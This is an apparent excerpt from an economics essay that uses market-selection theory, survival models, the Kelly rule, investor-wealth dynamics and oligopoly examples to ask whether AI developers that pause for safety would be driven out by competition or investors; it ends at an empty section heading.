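In the first, one firm makes mostly good x and another makes almost only good y, from the same input. Both firms maximize profit. People want the two goods together, as they might want printers and ink. If the x firm has too much of the capital, it produces too much x, the price of x falls and the firm loses money. The firm is then smaller in the next period, so x is scarce and its price jumps. If a 1% rise in the output of x relative to y lowers its relative price by less than about 2.5%, these swings die away and the economy settles at the textbook outcome. If the drop is larger, the swings continue.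 When the drop is 4%, for instance, and the x firm starts with 60% of the capital, the equations give it 40% in the next period, then 81%, 33% and 91%. Both firms stay in business, but the economy never settles on the mix of goods that would suit people best.

The second example is worse for the hypothesis. It has a similar pair of specialists and two other firms that each make a more even mix of x and y, but inefficiently. If the specialists split one of these firms' input in the right proportions, they could make as much x and 9% more y. Yet when people want the two goods together strongly enough, both specialists disappear and the two inefficient firms share the market. This can happen even if the specialists maximize profit and the other two do not.

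The theorem still holds in this case, because neither specialist earns a consistently higher return than the firms that outlast it. Specialists probably die out because price swings hurt them most. A specialist does very well in one period and very badly in the next, and a firm that loses half its capital has to double what is left to recover. Blume and Easley point out that if the specialists merged, the combined firm could divide its capital sensibly and the inefficient firms would disappear. Without a merger, the efficient methods may never become established. In simulations that began with only the two inefficient firms, an entrepreneur who discovered one of the specialists' methods lost everything, even after starting with a third of the economy's capital.

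Blume and Easley built these examples to show what can happen, and they give no evidence that real industries cycle this way. They also prove that if such an economy settles down with every technology in use, the outcome is efficient, which is more favorable to the hypothesis. For AI, the examples are mainly a reason not to read too much into current profits. As the leading developers expand, they change the prices of AI services, chips and skilled staff, so the company that earns the most now may not earn the most afterwards.

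### Why increasing returns upset the result

Blume and Easley have to rule out increasing returns, where each extra dollar a firm invests earns more than the one before, to prove that a profit maximizer displaces an equally patient rival. Suppose a maximizer gets back $1.30 for every dollar it invests, while a wasteful firm gets back $110 from its first $100 and $1.40 from each dollar after that. With $200 invested, the wasteful firm gets back $250, an average of $1.25 per dollar, so it looks less profitable. But its owner decides how much to save by considering the next dollar, which returns $1.40, and so has more reason than the maximizer's owner to keep money in the business. Once its capital passes $300, the wasteful firm also has the higher average return.

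With constant returns, a small firm that earns more per dollar than a large one will eventually overtake it, provided that their owners are equally patient. With increasing returns it may never do so, because size is itself an advantage. A well-run firm can lose merely because it started small, and a firm that falls behind for any reason can find it hard to recover. AI has a source of increasing returns, since training a model costs the same however many customers use it. The theorem's conclusion that efficient firms win in the end therefore applies poorly to frontier developers. A developer that pauses could be in more danger than the theorem implies, because a temporary loss of size might become permanent.

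### How far behind would a pause leave a developer?

A firm can lose market share for a very long time before the loss matters. If two firms start at the same size and one's continuously compounded growth rate stays g below the other's, its relative size after t years is e^(−gt), which falls to half in (ln 2)/g years. With a steady gap of 5 percentage points, that takes 0.693/0.05, or about 14 years. If growth is instead measured as an annual percentage, the same 5-point gap matters less when both firms grow very fast. A firm that grows by 195% a year takes about 41 years to fall to half the size of one that grows by 200%.

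A single pause, unlike slower growth, leaves a developer behind its rival by a fixed proportion. Suppose two developers of equal size have businesses that triple every year, and one stops growing for six weeks, then resumes its earlier rate. It will always be the size its rival was six weeks earlier, which is 3^(−6/52) ≈ 0.88 of its rival's current size, or about 12% smaller. It will still be about 12% smaller five years later, because both will have grown at the same rate since the pause.

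More generally, a pause of d years in a business that multiplies by G each year leaves the developer at G^(−d) of its rival's size:

| Length of pause | Business doubles yearly | Business triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 8% behind | 12% behind |
| Six months | 29% behind | 42% behind |
| One year | 50% behind | 67% behind |

These figures could overstate the cost of a pause in training, since a developer can usually keep selling its existing models, and its business might keep growing for a while.

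In the theorem's terms, a single pause lowers the running product once, so the developer's share falls but does not keep falling. Repeated pauses keep reducing it. A developer that stops for six weeks every year, in a business that otherwise triples annually, falls to half its rival's size in about five and a half years. If it stops for six weeks only one year in twenty, the same decline takes about 110 years on average, and no business triples every year for that long. In both cases the developer's share would approach zero if the pattern continued forever, so the theorem's long-run result is the same for both. But how often a cautious developer pauses matters a great deal to whether it will still be at the frontier in five years.

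All of this assumes that the pause only delays growth. The loss compounds if falling behind also slows the developer's later growth. Customers who leave during the pause may stay with the rival, which also has more revenue to spend on its next model. If developers use their best models to speed up their own research, the rival's research speeds up first. The pause could also leave the developer just short of the money it needs for its next model, in which case the initial 12% loss of size would lead to a much larger one.

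After the six-week pause, the developer's gap is 0.127, measured in logarithms. If its growth rate is about 5 percentage points lower for every 10% by which it trails, the gap grows to 0.127 × e^(0.5t) after t more years. That one pause would then put the developer 43% behind after three years and 79% behind after five. A weaker effect would slow the decline, but the gap would still widen at an increasing rate.

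Trailing can also raise a developer's growth rate. A developer that comes back from a pause may be able to copy what its rivals worked out in the meantime for less than they spent discovering it. If trailing by 10% raises its growth rate by 5 points instead of lowering it, the developer is only 3% behind after three years.

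## Does maximizing profit maximize the chance of survival when outcomes are uncertain?

Steady growth rates don't account for bad luck. A firm that earns $1 million a year on average can still lose $3 million in one year and go bankrupt if it has only $2 million in reserve. When earnings are random, the policy that makes a firm's owners richest on average may not keep the firm in business longest.

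### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm with a stock of capital. Its earnings in any period follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s per year, so it sometimes makes a loss. The owner can take money out at any time but can't put any back. If the firm starts with capital y, has earned X(t) in total by time t and has paid out W(t), its capital is

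Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

and it fails the first time this reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all the firm's payouts, discounted at the market interest rate r. If they used the value of the firm's earnings instead, the owner would do best never to take any money out, because a larger reserve keeps the firm earning for longer, and investors would never get a return.

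To maximize profit in this sense, the owner leaves a dollar in the firm only when it is worth more there than in hand. When the reserve is low, a dollar is worth more in the firm because it might prevent bankruptcy. Each further dollar adds less protection, and at some level, b*, a dollar is worth the same in either place. The owner withdraws everything above b*, so the reserve never exceeds it. Each time the reserve reaches b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it gets back. The chance may be small, but the firm faces it again after every return to b*, so with probability 1 it eventually fails. Dutta and Radner also prove that the average time until it fails is finite.

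*Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) traces the payout problem to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1957. *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments* (2026) describes the certainty of failure as a well-known drawback of a wide class of models in which owners can't put money back into the firm.

Dutta and Radner also let the firm choose among projects with different risks. A profit maximizer close to bankruptcy chooses almost as if only survival mattered. It takes its biggest risks when its reserve is full, at b*, because it then picks whichever project earns the most on average, however risky.

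### Four payout policies compared

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average with a variance of 4, which means a standard deviation of $2 million. It starts with $10 million, and the interest rate is 5%. If it pays out a fixed amount w each year, and w is less than m, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

With a payout of $0.5 million, the firm's capital grows by $0.5 million a year on average. Its chance of never failing is 1 − exp(−2.5), or about 92%.

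For the profit maximizer, b* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ), where θ and −λ are the two solutions of (s/2)x² + mx − r = 0. Here θ is 0.046 and λ is 0.546, so b* is about $8.4 million. The owner takes out $1.6 million on the first day and everything above $8.4 million from then on.

| Policy | Value of payouts | Chance of never failing | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at most $8.4 million (maximizes profit) | $21.6 million | 0% | 121 years |
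| Hold at most $16.8 million | $16.0 million | 0% | 8,600 years |
| Pay out $0.9 million a year | $15.2 million | 39% | Infinite |
| Pay out $0.5 million a year | $9.6 million | 92% | Infinite |

The last two averages are infinite because some of those firms never fail. But a firm that is certain to fail can still last a very long time. Doubling its maximum reserve multiplies its average life by about 70, because the relationship is roughly exponential. Larger swings in earnings shorten its average life. If the standard deviation were $4 million, b* would rise to $14.4 million, but the profit maximizer would last only about 26 years on average, even starting with a full reserve.

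The safest policy in the table requires $10 million of capital and produces payouts worth $9.6 million, so investors would do better to keep their money. The policy that pays out $0.9 million a year is worth well over $10 million and still gives the firm a fair chance of lasting forever.

### Can the survivors raise money?

Dutta and Radner's second result is that firms with a chance of lasting forever can find investors. They assume that investors care only about expected returns. A firm's potential return is what it could offer per dollar invested if its owner maximized profit. Supply and demand set the return that investors require. A firm that can only just meet the required return has to maximize profit to get funded, but a more productive firm can give up some profit and still get funded.

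For example, suppose a firm could produce payouts worth $2 for every dollar invested and investors require $1.60. The entrepreneur can run the firm as a profit maximizer would, but give investors 80% of what a profit maximizer would pay out and leave the other 20% in the firm. When an otherwise identical profit maximizer would go bankrupt, this firm still has those savings. It can then switch to a small fixed payout, which gives it a chance of surviving forever.

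This works if potential firms are diverse enough that hardly any share the highest potential return, or if starting a firm involves no sunk (unrecoverable) costs. If new firms keep arriving, those that never fail accumulate, while the number of profit maximizers levels off because they close about as fast as they arrive. In the long run, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers.

That long run can take thousands of years. Suppose that 99 profit maximizers and one firm that will never fail enter the market each year, and that the profit maximizers last 121 years on average, as in the example above. The number of profit maximizers levels off at around 12,000, and the firms that never fail take about 12,000 years to reach that number.

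In *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, Dutta and Sundaram (2001) study two groups whose members meet at random and can go bankrupt. Members of one group try to maximize expected profit from each meeting, while members of the other try to maximize their chance of surviving it. In the long run, the survival maximizers always make up more than half the population, but the profit maximizers hold at least half the wealth. A group's wealth matters more than its size at the frontier of AI, because a developer must be able to pay for the next model.

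For any of this to happen, some owners must want to keep more than b* in the firm. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, found that people do this readily. Participants managed an account whose balance moved up and down at random, and set a limit above which they withdrew the excess. They were paid only for withdrawals, and lost any money left in the account when the round ended. They moved towards the most profitable limit when it also gave them good odds of avoiding bankruptcy, but kept hoarding cash when it didn't. Oprea shows in a *Supplement* to the paper that ordinary risk aversion can't explain the hoarding, because the typical participant could have had safer earnings, and higher ones on average, by keeping less in the account.

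### Limits of the model

Owners in the main model can't rescue a firm that runs out of money. In *An optimization dichotomy for capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend strategies*, Renaud, Roch and Simard (2023) let owners do so at a cost. They prove that the best policy is either to add money every time the firm's cash reaches zero or never to add any. If rescues are cheap enough, the profit maximizer therefore never fails. Dutta and Radner anticipated this objection, arguing that owners will eventually give up if each rescue costs more than the last. But rescues may not keep getting more expensive, because a firm that has grown since its last one could find the next easier to arrange.

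The main model also leaves out takeovers. An outsider could buy a firm that holds too much cash and pay the cash out, and Dutta and Radner accept that this threat may limit hoarding. Imitation matters less, because it would restrict funding to profit maximizers only if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Any delay in copying leaves some firms with slack. The firms in the model also don't compete for customers. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximizers.

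For AI, the most important assumption is probably decreasing returns. In the model, extra capital adds too little to earnings to justify leaving it in the firm indefinitely. A developer that can turn every extra billion dollars into a more profitable AI model has little reason to pay anything out, so it may be far from b*, though it could still fail by spending too much on one AI model.

### The Kelly rule

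In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a bet on heads pays even money. A player who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each flip multiplies it by 1 + f after heads and by 1 − f after tails. Expected wealth grows by 0.2f per flip, so staking everything maximizes it, at 20% per flip. But a player who does this loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, and so has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips.

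Over many flips, about 60% land heads, and the growth rate of the player's wealth approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f = 0.2, at about 2% per flip. If a player stakes 10%, wealth grows by 1.5% per flip. A player who stakes 40% loses about 0.2% per flip in the long run, even though expected wealth rises by 8% per flip. The expected value is high only because a few very lucky sequences of flips produce enormous fortunes. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) gives a proof that no other betting rule has a higher long-run growth rate than Kelly's.

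In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each to bet on this coin for half an hour. Most were finance and economics students or young finance professionals, and they knew the odds. Even so, 28% went bust, and 18 people bet everything on a single flip. Haghani and Dewey calculated that someone who staked 20% on each of 300 flips, with no cap on winnings, would end up with more than $3 million on average, but the median result would be about $10,500.

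In 1992 Blume and Easley applied the same idea to a market where the traders' own bets determine the odds. In such a market, a trader whose rule always gives their share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. When everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, the winning rule is to divide bets according to the true probabilities, which for this coin means 60% on heads and 40% on tails. In the long run, a trader who does this gains about 2% per flip on one who splits the money equally, and about 37% per flip on one who puts 90% on heads. Traders can therefore lose wealth share by being too cautious or not cautious enough, and one who maximizes expected wealth can lose everything to one who doesn't.

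Blume and Easley later found an exception. If traders choose how much to save and can insure against every possible event, only their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs affect whether they keep a share of the wealth, not their attitudes to risk. But an AI developer can't insure against every way its next model might fall short, so the Kelly rule is probably the better guide to its finances. A developer that spends nearly everything on one training run may be unable to pay for a second, even if the first was a good bet.

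### Would survival favour a developer that pauses?

Dutta and Radner's result shows that a firm can fall short of maximum profit and still survive if its reserves are large enough. It does not show that the market favours willingness to pause, because their long-lived firms build larger reserves by giving up payouts, while a developer that pauses earns less, which leaves it with a smaller reserve.

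In the formula for the fixed-payout firm, the chance of survival depends on the gap between average earnings and payouts, m − w, so the firm can offset lower average earnings by cutting its payout by the same amount. If being willing to pause costs the example firm $0.1 million a year on average, with no change in its risks, it can cut its payout from $0.5 million to $0.4 million and keep its 92% chance of never failing. If it pauses once at the start and loses $3 million, or three years' average earnings, its chance drops to 83%, while a firm with the same finances that would never pause stays at 92%.

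This changes if recklessness puts the developer itself in danger. Suppose a reckless developer's growth rate is 5 percentage points higher than a cautious one's, but each year it has a 10% chance of an accident that halves its own business and leaves its rival unharmed. Using continuously compounded rates, those accidents lower its long-run growth by 0.10 × ln 2, or 6.9 points a year. The cautious developer therefore pulls ahead in the long run. With a 5% chance of an accident, the reckless developer would lose only 3.5 points and would stay ahead. More generally, if g is its advantage in growth, p is the yearly chance of an accident and L is the fraction of the business an accident destroys, the reckless developer falls behind when

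p × ln(1/(1 − L)) > g

Selection of this kind can take too long to help. If a thousand gamblers stake everything on each flip of Kelly's coin, about six of them will still have money after ten flips, each with 1,024 times what they started with. Together, those six will have about four times the total that a thousand gamblers staking 20% on each flip would have on average. Anyone judging by results at that point would conclude that staking everything works. After thirty flips, the chance that at least one of the thousand still has money is about 1 in 4,500. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the one in front could be a reckless company that has been lucky so far.

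Now suppose that the reckless developer's accident halves both businesses, so neither gains on the other. The reckless developer's growth rate is still 5 points higher, so it pulls ahead however likely such accidents are. The cautious developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely, but it protects its rival just as much as itself. If a disaster destroys both companies, there is no later competition in which caution could be an advantage. Market selection therefore doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage for creating a risk that falls equally on its rivals, even if that risk is the most serious one it creates.

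Many accidents would fall in between. A developer whose model causes a public scandal might lose half its business through lawsuits and departing customers, while a rival loses 30% because people come to distrust AI in general. The developer at fault would then be about 29% smaller relative to its rival, and only that relative loss would count against it in selection. A shared disaster can even hurt the cautious developer more. If governments responded to an accident by shutting down every AI service for a year, the developer with the smallest reserve would be the most likely to go bankrupt, whether or not it had caused the accident.

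## Will investors withhold money from firms that do not maximize profit?

Frontier developers raise very large sums from outside investors, so a cautious one could fail if investors refused to pay for its next model, well before slow growth made it too small to matter. The capital-market version of Friedman's argument predicts this refusal, which requires investors to recognize the less profitable firm and to care more about profit than about anything else the firm offers.

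### From selecting firms to selecting investors

Blume and Easley added a capital market to their model of firms that grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Owners can lend to each other and put their savings into any firm, and each firm pays out its revenue to investors in proportion to what they put in. If everyone foresees prices and returns correctly, all the money goes to the firms with the highest return. A firm that would return $1.25 on the dollar when another returns $1.30 gets nothing and never opens. The economy also reaches the textbook outcome, without the endless price swings that could ruin efficient specialists when firms could invest only their own earnings.

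Blume and Easley were not satisfied with this result, even though it appears to support Friedman completely, because it involves no selection. The model assumes that investors already know every firm's return, so no inefficient firm ever operates and the market has none to remove.

An inefficient firm can raise money only if investors disagree about returns and some of them overrate the firm. It can stay open as long as those investors keep their wealth and continue to overrate it, but it closes if they lose their wealth. Economists therefore have to work out which investors will keep their wealth in order to predict which firms will survive.

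Blume and Easley built an example in which investors who mistakenly back a wasteful firm keep their wealth. Firms X and Y are both efficient and make different mixes of two goods. A wasteful copy of Y gets only 80% as much output from the same inputs. A stubborn investor always puts 87.5% of their savings into X and 12.5% into the copy. A textbook investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were well informed. At those prices X and Y offer the same return, so the textbook investor doesn't mind how their money is split between them, and the rule Blume and Easley assume for the split puts too little into X. The goods that X mainly makes become scarce and its return rises. The stubborn investor, who owns mostly X, can then earn more overall than the textbook investor, despite the money wasted on the copy.

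The textbook investor never drives out the stubborn one unless they start with about 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise, the textbook investor's share eventually fluctuates between roughly 38% and 71%, and the wasteful firm keeps receiving roughly 4% to 8% of all investment. These results depend on the particular rule, and Blume and Easley note that other rules would let the textbook investor win from any starting point.

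An investor whose forecasts were correct no matter what other people did would do better. In one example, such an investor competes with an equally patient rival who backs only inefficient firms, and the rival's share of investment shrinks to zero. But Blume and Easley doubt that anyone could forecast this well. If a rival moved all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, the perfect forecaster would have to make an offsetting move at exactly the same time.

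### Which investors keep their wealth?

Economists have a more precise result for complete markets, where investors can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) show how patience and accurate beliefs together determine which investors survive in such a market, meaning that their share of the wealth does not shrink to zero. The result holds if the economy's total wealth stays within fixed limits.

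Relative entropy measures how far an investor's beliefs are from the truth. If event s has a true probability pₛ and the investor gives it a probability qₛ, the relative entropy is

Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ)

This is zero if the investor is right about every event, and positive otherwise. An investor with discount factor β has a survival index of

ln β − relative entropy

and any investor whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually loses their whole share.

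Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show how this happens when investors have logarithmic utility. Each investor divides their savings among the possible events in proportion to how likely they think each one is. When an event occurs, an investor's wealth relative to a rival's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome in each period, and one investor puts the chance of heads at 50% and another at 60%. Heads multiplies the accurate investor's relative wealth by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. After one of each, the accurate investor has gained about 4% on the other, or about 2% per toss, which is the relative entropy of the other investor's beliefs.

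So far the two are equally patient. If the mistaken investor is more patient, the result can change:

| | Accurate investor | Patient investor |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of heads | 50% | 60% |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Log of discount factor | −0.051 | −0.020 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.041 |

The patient investor has the higher index and eventually owns nearly everything. The accurate investor's relative wealth halves about every 65 periods. The price of a claim that pays $1 on heads is an average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it drifts towards 60 cents even though the coin is fair. The accurate investor's share shrinks because of a preference for spending sooner, not because of a mistake. With these beliefs, a discount factor of just over 0.97 would be enough for the patient investor to win.

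An investor who overrates a cautious developer's prospects could therefore keep funding it indefinitely, as long as they spent little enough of their wealth on other things.

Two equally patient investors can also be equally wrong, as when one believes a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads and the other believes 40%. Blume and Easley show that neither disappears, but their shares of the wealth never settle. Each will at times hold almost all of it, and the price swings between about 40 and 60 cents. A company that only one of them believed in could find it easy to raise money in some decades and very hard in others.

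Learning from experience doesn't guarantee that an investor survives in the market. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible models of the market and updates the probability of each as results come in. A no-regret learner tries to limit regret, the gap between what they earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned. Even a no-regret learner whose total regret grows only with the logarithm of time can lose their whole share of the market's wealth to a Bayesian whose list includes the correct model.

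Such losses can take a very long time to matter. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes two Bayesian investors who both learn the truth, but one has an extra unknown quantity to estimate. That investor's wealth relative to the other's falls roughly as one over the square root of time, so halving it from its level at period 100 takes until about period 400. A frontier developer will have raised all the money it needs, or failed to, long before then.

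### When mistaken investors win

The survival index no longer predicts who survives if investors cannot trade on every event. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, the only way to save is an asset that doubles an investor's money each period, but an optimist expects it to triple the money. The optimist saves more than the accurate investor because he expects a higher return, and therefore gets richer. They start with equal wealth, but the accurate investor has only 31% of their combined wealth by the third period and 2.5% by the tenth. If they could have bet against each other on the return, the optimist would have lost instead.

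Investors in private companies are in a similar position. They can buy shares if the company agrees to sell, but they usually cannot bet against a company they think is overvalued. Optimists about a private AI developer can therefore keep their money longer than they would in a complete market, whether the developer is cautious or reckless.

The limit on total wealth matters as well. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models an economy that grows without limit, in which investors spend their money only at the end. Investors who strongly dislike risk then own fewer shares than would make their wealth grow fastest, and moderate optimism can correct this by leading them to take more risk. In one of the paper's numerical cases, output grows by 12% a year on average with a standard deviation of 18%, and investors have a risk aversion of 5,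 compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. The paper's formula implies that anyone who expects growth of between 12% and about 38% outlasts an investor who knows the true figure, while anyone who expects growth outside that range loses out.

Kogan and colleagues also found that investors can affect prices after they have lost nearly all their wealth. In a simple example, a share is worth 50 cents until a new trader arrives with almost no money and spends it mainly on claims that pay when the share's dividend is very low. Because there is so little to pay out in those cases, even small purchases sharply raise the price of the claims, and the share price falls to about 25 cents. So even if the market eliminated everyone with a certain view of AI companies, their view could go on affecting for some time what those companies pay to raise money.

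*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) gives an older, weaker argument that mistaken investors can survive. In its model, noise traders, who trade on false beliefs, misjudge how variable returns are and take too much risk. This earns them higher returns on average, and they can come to own most of the wealth with a probability close to one. But the model assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if noise traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors might be able to profit from those mistakes.

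Blume and Easley also challenge the claim that a few lucky noise traders can keep the group's total wealth high even though most of its members lose money. The claim holds in a model with infinitely many noise traders, because a few of them will always have been extraordinarily lucky. In Blume and Easley's simplified version, with any fixed number of traders, even the lucky ones eventually fall behind, like the gamblers who staked everything on each toss of Kelly's coin.

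The most recent challenge concerns investors' preferences. In the models behind the survival index, one number describes both how much an investor dislikes risk and how unwilling they are to move spending from one year to another. Recursive preferences describe the two with separate numbers, as QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that for a wide range of plausible preferences, investors with less accurate beliefs can then dominate the market or share it permanently with those whose beliefs are more accurate. An optimist who has lost most of their money may still expect excellent returns and save more in response, which lets them recover.

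The result that accurate investors win is therefore correct, but it depends on conditions that the market for shares in AI developers doesn't meet. Investors can't trade on every event, and nothing keeps total wealth within fixed limits. So we can't tell from theory alone whether the people who fund a less profitable developer will run out of money.

### Investors who accept lower returns

Some investors knowingly fund a firm that will earn less because they approve of what it does. Market selection barely affects these investors. Suppose someone keeps 10% of their wealth in a firm that returns 6% a year, when they could have earned 8% elsewhere. Their overall return drops by 0.2 percentage points. They would take more than 350 years to become half as rich as an otherwise identical investor, and they could avoid falling behind at all by spending a little less.

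Such investors may not have enough money to change how firms behave. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), by Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner, models a market in which green investors refuse to own shares in polluting firms. Other investors then have to hold more of those shares than they would like, which makes their savings riskier, so they will do it only at a lower price. A polluting firm therefore has to sell a larger stake in itself for each dollar it raises, and if this costs more than cleaning up, the firm cleans up. With realistic figures, green investors needed more than 20% of all funds before any polluter cleaned up. At the time, they had at most 10%.

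Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen were more sceptical in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They showed that the effect of a boycott on a firm's cost of capital, meaning the return it must offer investors, depends on how much wealth takes part, how much of the market it targets, and how closely the targeted shares move with other shares. In a simple version of the standard model of share prices, the boycotted firms have to offer an extra return of about

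P × d × (1 − ρ²) × g/(1 − g)

where P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, d is the boycotted firms' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other firms, and g is the fraction of wealth that joins the boycott.

Suppose the market risk premium is 6%, boycotted firms make up 5% of the market, their returns have a 0.8 correlation with those of other firms, and investors with 10% of all wealth take part in the boycott. The boycotted firms would then have to offer an extra return of only 0.012 percentage points, or $1.2 million a year on $10 billion of capital. The effect is small because the boycotted shares are a close substitute for others, so a slightly higher return is enough to get the remaining investors to buy them. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded from market data that boycotts have too little effect to change firms'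 investment decisions. They also found no detectable change in the cost of capital when firms gained or lost socially responsible status.

The estimate suggests that refusing to buy a reckless developer's shares would do little to restrain it, because other investors will pay almost as much for them. For the same reason, a cautious developer would lose little if some investors disliked it. But the estimate only covers investors who avoid a firm for reasons other than its profits. If pausing makes a developer less profitable, its shares are worth less to every investor who cares about money.

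Shareholders can also use their votes. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should do what their shareholders want, which may not be to maximize the share price. One example is a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings would achieve little by donating their share of the profit to gun control, because not selling the magazines is much cheaper than undoing the harm they cause. The argument applies well to an AI developer that pauses, since no donation can undo the release of a dangerous model.

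Voting for restraint is also cheap for a small shareholder. If a pause would cost a $100 billion company $5 billion, someone with $10,000 of its shares would lose $500. But Hart and Zingales warn that takeovers can cause an "amoral drift". A buyer who plans to drop the restraint can offer more for the shares than they are currently worth. Each small shareholder knows that their decision won't determine whether the takeover succeeds, so they might as well take the money, even if they would have voted against the buyer's plan.

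*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, by Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, examines whether responsible investors can change anything when firms can get as much money as they want from people who care only about profit. It finds that they can, but only if they accept a loss in return for a change that would not otherwise happen. Buying shares in a firm that is already clean achieves little. On this reasoning, a fund that wanted more caution in AI would have to offer a developer better terms than other investors in exchange for a commitment to pause. The fund would need to cover only the cost of that commitment, not all of the developer's funding.

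### Raising money for the next model

Investors who care only about profit may also fund a cautious developer if its shares are cheap enough. This can't happen in Blume and Easley's model, because a firm passes on whatever its capital earns and has nothing else to offer investors. A real developer may have a valuable AI model or many customers, and its existing owners can offer new investors a larger share of the resulting profits. A more productive firm can therefore raise money without maximizing profit, as in Dutta and Radner's model.

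Suppose a developer needs $10 billion and would be worth $100 billion after raising it if it were certain never to pause. New investors would want 10% of the company. If its willingness to pause lowers its average profit by 2%, it is worth $98 billion and has to sell 10.2%. If investors were much more worried and valued it at only $50 billion, it would have to sell 20%. That would hurt the existing owners and might weaken their control, but the developer would still get its money. It would be unable to raise the $10 billion only if investors thought it would be worth less than that afterwards.

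The margin is much narrower when the developer needs more. The most that its value can fall before no deal is possible is

1 − K/V

where K is the amount it needs and V is what it would be worth afterwards without any prospect of a pause. A developer that needs $10 billion and would be worth $100 billion can lose up to 90% of its value and still raise the money. If it needs $60 billion, it can lose only 40%. In that case, a valuation of $50 billion would leave it unable to raise the money even if it offered new investors the entire company.

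A responsible fund could fill the gap, but it would have to accept a loss of at least $10 billion, and more if the existing owners kept anything. Socially motivated money can therefore significantly help a developer that needs modest funding, but it would probably help much less if the developer had to raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

Disagreement between investors also helps a cautious developer less when it needs to raise more money. Suppose that investors who share its view of safety have $15 billion to spend and think it will be worth $100 billion, while more doubtful investors have $60 billion and think it will be worth $70 billion. The developer can raise $10 billion from the first group alone, but to raise $60 billion it needs at least $45 billion from the second group, and must offer terms that they will accept.

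A cautious developer may have to go back to investors before each new model. If its reputation for caution raised the chance of each fundraising round failing from 5% to 10%, its chance of getting through five rounds would fall from 77% to 59%. A developer might lose its place at the frontier after one failed round, even if its existing business was making money.

But instead of refusing, investors with that much power can offer the money on condition that the developer weakens its rules on pausing or gives them a say in when it pauses. The developer would then get its funding and stay at the frontier, but be less cautious than before. This is adaptation, and anyone who looked only for cautious developers that had run out of money would miss it.

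## What changes when rivals are few and being first pays most?

A developer at the frontier of AI has only a handful of rivals, and it has to consider them as well as its investors. The classic selection argument assumes many small firms, none of which can move the market price alone. When there are only a few firms, each one's decisions change what the others earn, and a firm that maximizes its own profit may not outlast its rivals.

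### Outlasting a rival by hurting it

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. If both firms maximize profit, each makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. In this outcome, called a Cournot equilibrium, neither firm could earn more by changing its output alone.

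Now suppose that one firm makes 6 units and the other stays at 4. The price falls to $2, and they earn $12 and $8. The aggressive firm loses $4 of profit and its rival loses $8. If a firm needs $10 to stay in business, the rival closes. The aggressive firm can then sell its 6 units at $6 each and earn $36, the most any firm could earn in this market. But if a firm needs $13, both close, although both would have survived if they had maximized profit.

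In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) called such behaviour "spiteful" and used it to show that Friedman's claim is not generally true. A spiteful firm is more likely to go bankrupt than if it maximized profit, but less likely to than its competitors. This requires market power, because a firm too small to affect the price can't hurt its competitors by producing more.

A developer that pauses does the opposite of Schaffer's spiteful firm. In the example, it would be like a firm that cuts its output to 2 units while its rival stays at 4:

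| First firm's output | First firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | $12 | $8 |
| 4 units | $16 | $16 |
| 2 units | $12 | $24 |

The first firm gives up $4 of profit whether it makes 6 units or 2. Making 6 puts it $4 ahead of its rival, while making 2 leaves it $12 behind. So a cautious developer can take little comfort from the fact that profit maximizers don't always win, because the maximizers may lose to more aggressive firms.

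### Copying whoever is ahead

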